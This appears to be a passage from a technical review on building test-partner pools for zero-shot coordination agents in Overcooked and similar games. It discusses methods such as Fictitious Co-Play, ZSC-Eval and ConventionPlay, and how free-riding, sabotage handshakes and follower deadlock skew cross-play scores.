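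Ten runs in an Overcooked kitchen called Large Room fell into three groups, and Ni and colleagues trained one specialist partner for each group. During a game, their agent predicts what its partner is trying to do, works out which group the partner resembles, and switches to the matching specialist. In six of seven kitchens, this did at least as well as a single agent trained with the whole pool. This also partly answers the dispute about agreement, because an agent that can recognise its partner's habits doesn't need to have agreed on them beforehand.

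The method may make the groups look more clear-cut than they are. When Ni and colleagues fixed the number of groups at anything from two to five, average performance stayed at roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on their scale. Removing the grouping lowered performance, but the results don't identify one correct number of groups.

High cross-play means that agents are compatible, not that they behave alike, so free-riding needs extra care here. For whole runs in the two-action game, the similarity is 1 if the same seat free-rides in both and 0.375 if the roles are reversed. The method would therefore usefully split the runs by which seat does the work. It fails if the tester applies it to individual agents and uses copies of each agent for the self-play scores, because a worker and a free-rider then get a similarity of 1.6/0.6 = 2.7, and two free-riders get 0/0.

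The tester can instead compare rows of the agent-by-agent matrix and group the agents that succeed and fail with the same partners. Workers have one pattern of scores and free-riders have another, so this method identifies both roles even though two free-riders never succeed together. It would also separate two conventions in the pet game, so to tell roles from conventions, the tester still has to check whether agents do well within their own group or only with the other group.

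## Purpose-built test partners and people

In the two-action game, where one worker is enough to earn the reward, the choice of test partners determines whether a free-rider scores higher than a worker. With a partner that always works, a free-rider's pair averages 0.8 and a worker's pair averages 0.6. With an idle partner, the averages are 0 and 0.8. The free-rider therefore scores higher only if fewer than 20% of the test partners are idle. A tester who picks only skilled partners, which seems a natural choice, would rank the free-riders first.

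When the test partners come from other seeds or algorithms, the tester gets whatever mix of behaviour those runs happen to produce. The tester can instead build partners for the purpose or recruit people.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, wanted an agent that could cook with people in Overcooked without having trained on any human games. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), has two stages:

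1. They trained 32 agents in self-play with different seeds and kept three versions of each: the untrained network, the version that reached half of the final score, and the finished agent.
2. They froze these 96 partners and trained one new agent with all of them. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

The different seeds supply different conventions, and the different versions supply different levels of skill.

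The baselines for FCP were self-play, population play (32 agents that learn together in random pairs), and an agent that trained alongside an imitation of human players. This imitation was a network that learned to copy people from half of the data in 25 recorded games between humans. A second network learned from the other half and served as the imitation for testing.

FCP scored significantly higher than the other methods with all three groups of held-out partners. The table shows the average number of soups per game across five kitchens for FCP and for a version trained only with finished partners.

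| Test partners | FCP | FCP with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| 60 self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The version of FCP trained only with skilled partners delivered about one soup per game when paired with an untrained partner, although a single cook can make soup alone in four of the five kitchens. A free-rider would score like this, but so would an agent that had learned only half of the job or one that couldn't cope with a partner wandering at random. The comparison also favours full FCP, because a third of its training partners were untrained networks.

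Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents and earned 10 cents per soup. Teams with FCP delivered the most soups. The agent trained with models that imitated humans beat self-play but did not differ significantly from population play. FCP again did much worse when it trained without the early versions of its partners.

The main results were the same in both tests: FCP came first, training with imitated humans beat self-play, and the early versions helped. This supports using held-out agents as a quick first filter. But it is not a severe test of them, because FCP's lead was large enough that it would probably have shown up with many other pools too. Scores also did not reflect a difference that mattered to participants, who delivered about as many soups with the agent trained with imitated humans as with the population-play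 agent but significantly preferred the former.

The researchers also logged how often each player moved, and found that people moved rarely. A person therefore does less per step than the partners a trained agent is used to. FCP prepares an agent for this, but self-play and population play don't. FCP itself moved in about 35% of steps, more than any other agent in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where a counter separates the cooks. Movement is an ambiguous measure of effort, though, because a blocked cook can't move. Strouse and colleagues interpret FCP's frequent movement as a sign of fewer collisions.

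### Partners with preferences of their own

Self-play agents make convenient test partners, but they may closely resemble the partners that the agent under test trained with. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *ZSC-Eval* (2024), make this objection and offer a toolkit that builds test partners differently:

1. It draws a random reward function, which adds bonuses or penalties for a few events to the normal game reward. An event might be picking up a plate.
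2. One player learns from this altered reward while its partner learns from the normal one. The first becomes a candidate test partner with its own habits. The second is approximately its best response, meaning the policy that scores highest with that partner.
3. The toolkit counts the events in each best response's games and selects the set of candidates whose best responses differ most.
4. It adds an earlier version of each selected partner, from when the pair scored about half as much.

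The third step compares best responses because two partners can behave differently and still need the same help. If θᵢ is the list of event counts for best response i, the toolkit fills a matrix K with the products Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ and looks for the set of best responses whose matrix has the largest determinant. With two kinds of event, best responses with counts of (3, 0) and (0, 3) give a determinant of 81, while two that both have counts of (3, 0) give 0.

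Researchers can use this procedure to produce free-riders deliberately. The definition allows negative weights, and a penalty for handling onions gives a partner its own reason to leave that work to others. The selection step may even favour such partners, because the determinant tends to be larger when the best responses are busier. For example, counts of (6, 0) and (0, 6) give a determinant of 1,296. A best response is busiest when its partner leaves it most of the work.

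Wang and colleagues score an agent by dividing its result with each test partner by the best response's result with the same partner. This is fairer than a plain average, because an agent that delivers two soups with a very weak partner gets the full score if no agent could have delivered more. But they average only the middle half of these ratios, to limit the influence of outliers. If 5 of 20 test partners are idle and the agent under test is a free-rider, it scores zero with those five. These zeros fall in the lowest quarter, so they are left out of both the average and the range of the middle half, which Wang and colleagues suggest as a measure of spread.

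To check the toolkit, they had people play with agents from five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens. They ranked the methods by their scores with people and compared this ranking with the one from each kind of test partner. In the table, 1 means the rankings were identical and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
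| Imitation of people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

A method's ranking can depend heavily on the pool of test partners. In Counter Circuit, COLE, a method that trains with an evolving population, ranked first when tested with self-play partners but fourth out of five when tested with people.

The evidence for ZSC-Eval is encouraging but limited. Plain self-play came last with every kind of partner, so the comparison depends on the order of the other four methods. A random order of those four would reach 0.90 or more one time in six. The toolkit's advantage over imitated humans comes from one kitchen. HSP, one of the five methods, also trains with partners that have hidden preferences, much like ZSC-Eval's test partners, which could favour HSP. In Coordination Ring, HSP ranked second with ZSC-Eval's partners and third with people, but a difference of one place could easily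 be chance.

### Partners that sabotage strangers

Another way to get varied partners is to train them to be incompatible. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, start with one self-play pair and add new ones. Each new pair tries to score well with itself and badly with whichever earlier pair suits it best:

maximise J(new, new) − α J(new, old)

Here α is the weight on incompatibility. This objective is meant to push the new pair to find a different way to do the task, since just taking different routes around the same kitchen wouldn't lower the cross-play score.

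Agents can satisfy this objective more easily by recognising strangers and sabotaging the game with them. In an example from Overcooked, a cook starts by putting a plate in an odd place. Its training partner has learned to pick the plate up, and the two then cook normally. If nobody picks up the plate, the first cook treats its partner as a stranger and stops cooperating. Sarkar and colleagues call this signal a handshake. It takes a few steps at most, so it hardly changes the pair's self-play score.

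A low score with such a partner shows only that the agent under test didn't know the handshake, since an excellent cook and a lazy one would both fail. Dividing by the best response's score, as Wang and colleagues do, wouldn't correct for this, because the best response has learned the handshake and does well. ZSC-Eval avoids the problem when training the partners, by keeping the game reward in every partner's objective and never rewarding a partner for hurting a stranger.

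Sabotage can also look like free-riding, because a saboteur can ruin a game by doing nothing for the rest of it. A tester could tell the two apart by completing the handshake manually, for example by moving the plate and letting the game continue from there. A saboteur should then start working, while a free-rider should stay idle.

Sarkar and colleagues use mixed-play to discourage sabotage. Each training game begins with a random mixture of moves from the training partner and from a stranger. It switches to pure self-play at a random moment, and from then on the pair earns the normal reward. An agent can no longer conclude from a failed handshake that the rest of the game will be with a stranger, so it risks losing reward if it sabotages the game.

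They tested this in Balance Beam, where two players stand on a line with five positions. Both must move at every step, and they score by landing on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large loss. The table describes the second pair they trained at different weights on mixed-play.

| Weight on mixed-play | Self-play | Cross-play with the first pair | Cross-play games where a player steps off |
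|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% |

At a mixed-play weight of 0.5, the second pair plays perfectly with itself but badly with the first, so the two conventions are incompatible. Without mixed-play, the cross-play score is 0.59 points lower, and at least part of that difference comes from players deliberately stepping off the line. A tester who used partners trained without mixed-play would blame the agent under test for damage the partner did. A weight of 1 is too high, because the second pair then matched the first pair's play exactly in 24% of cross-play games and so added less variety.

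Sarkar and colleagues also trained agents on the resulting pools and had 25 people play with them in Coordination Ring. The agent trained on the pool with mixed-play averaged 3.68 soups, compared with 2.48 for the agent trained on the pool without it and 2.08 for plain self-play. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. Training with good-faith partners therefore seems to prepare agents better for playing with people too, at least in this layout.

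### Scoring higher with unfamiliar partners

An agent normally does best with the kind of partner it trained with. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, report an exception. Their game is a version of Lunar Lander in which one player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone. The agent under test always has the main engine. Its partners come from four families:

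- Constrained partners have human-like limits. They react 140 to 190 milliseconds late on average, hold each key for at least 80 milliseconds and miss small changes in speed and tilt.
- PBT partners come from a population of agents that train with one another.
- FCP partners come from 15 training runs, with three skill levels from each.
- MARL partners learned from scratch together with one main-engine agent, the two taking turns to update.

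Simmons and colleagues trained ten agents with each of the four partner families, then tested every agent with 15 partners from each family, almost all of them new to that agent, for a total of 96,000 games. The last column below is the held-out average without the constrained partners, calculated from the other averages in the paper.

| Agent trained with | Own family | Three held-out families | Change | Change without constrained partners |
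|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 | – |
| PBT | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 | −10.0 |
| FCP | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 | −22.5 |
| MARL | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 | +4.6 |

The constrained agent scores higher with held-out partners than with its own family because that family is the hardest to work with. Constrained partners react late and misjudge the craft's motion, which lowers the score whoever runs the main engine. The PBT, FCP and MARL agents averaged about 193, 183 and 174 with constrained partners. These scores count toward the three agents' held-out averages, which explains much of their drop with held-out partners.

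Comparing different agents with the same partners is more informative. With PBT partners, the PBT agent scored 277.9 and the constrained agent about 273. With FCP partners, the FCP agent scored 280.1 and the constrained agent about 277. Training with a family therefore added only about 4 or 5 points over training with constrained partners. With constrained partners, the FCP agent scored 20.8 points lower than the constrained agent and the PBT agent 10.5 points lower, though the second difference could be chance.

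Simmons and colleagues accept that the changes aren't directly comparable between agents, and that in the fairer comparison the constrained agent is level with PBT and FCP. They also conclude that PBT and FCP agents depend on the procedure that made their partners. The figures support a weaker claim, that this dependence shows mainly when the partners are slow and clumsy.

The agents' average scores also varied most across partners in the constrained family, with a standard deviation of more than 100 points across its 15 members, compared with 7 to 29 for the other families. A different draw of 15 constrained partners could therefore move the family's average by tens of points. This partly explains why the 95% confidence interval for the gain of 63.1 runs from 23.1 to 125.3.

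To see whether constrained partners resemble people, the researchers had 20 beginners fly the craft alone. On most of 22 measures, the constrained agents were closer to the beginners than unconstrained agents were. For example, people held a side thruster for 298 milliseconds on average, compared with 280 for constrained agents and 47 for unconstrained ones. Despite their realistic reaction times, however, the constrained agents were busier than people. They left both controls alone for only 31% of the time, compared with 45% for both people and unconstrained agents.

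Nobody yet knows which family best predicts results with people in this game. Simmons and colleagues plan to have 100 participants play with all four kinds of agent, then compare how the agents rank with people and how they rank in cross-play.

### A pool that can expose free-riding

None of these pools was built specifically to test for free-riding. Such a pool would need some partners that do nothing and some that do the whole task. The idle partners should stand where they block nobody, because otherwise a low score may come from obstruction. Untrained networks are a poor substitute for idle partners because they wander. Training an agent alongside an idle one could produce a partner that does the whole task. This won't work in games such as Lunar Lander with split controls or Forced Coordination, where neither player can finish the task alone.

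The tester also has to record what each player does in every game, because two idle players aren't necessarily free-riders. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) point out in *ConventionPlay* that most methods for training agents to play with unfamiliar partners produce followers. The agent trains with partners that each stick to one convention, so it learns to wait and see which one its partner uses, and two followers paired together may both wait.

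ConventionPlay trains an agent with fixed partners and with partners that can adapt to some conventions but not others. The agent learns to try a valuable convention first and give way if its partner doesn't respond. In a game where two players score by choosing the same action, and some actions are worth more than others, ConventionPlay scored slightly lower than FCP with fixed partners (36.6 against 37.4 on a normalised scale) but much higher with adaptive partners (52.6 against 24.0).

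Some of the test partners are hand-written. In the matching game, one type repeats a default action until the other player plays a different action that it knows, and copies that action from then on. In Task-Relay, two players build an object by passing it back and forth and applying tools, and they can finish it in five ways. The hand-written partner leaves the choice to the other player and does its share once that player has chosen a way it knows.

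The next table shows Task-Relay scores with learned partners instead of hand-written ones, when all five ways are worth the same. SyKLRBR trains agents in levels, with each level trained as a best response to the levels below it.

| Agent under test | Fixed partners | Adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| FCP | 90.0 | 82.7 |
| SyKLRBR, five levels | 87.6 | 8.6 |
| ConventionPlay | 83.1 | 83.2 |

Sriraman and colleagues attribute the poor results in Task-Relay to deadlock, in which each player repeats harmless actions while it waits for the other to commit. They report the same weakness with the hand-written partners. A matrix of leaders and followers could therefore contain dark cells where both players do nothing, just like the cells that pair two free-riders. Yet a follower isn't saving itself any effort. Its behaviour with a partner that takes the lead shows the difference:

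| Agent under test | With an idle partner | With a partner that takes the lead and can do the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | works, task done | works, task done |
| Follower | waits, task not done | works, task done |
| Free-rider | idles, task not done | idles, task done |

The last two rows can have the same scores, so only the record of effort distinguishes a follower from a free-rider. The effort-and-role test for the two-action game can then use these labels to predict which pairs of trained agents will fail.

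When the agent's partner is a person, the tester needs to record both players' effort even more carefully. In Sarkar and colleagues' experiment, participants complained that the agents from self-play and from one of the other methods "just stood around the onions and did nothing". A person who notices this can take over the whole job. The team may then get a respectable score, and only the log of each player's actions will show that the agent was idle.
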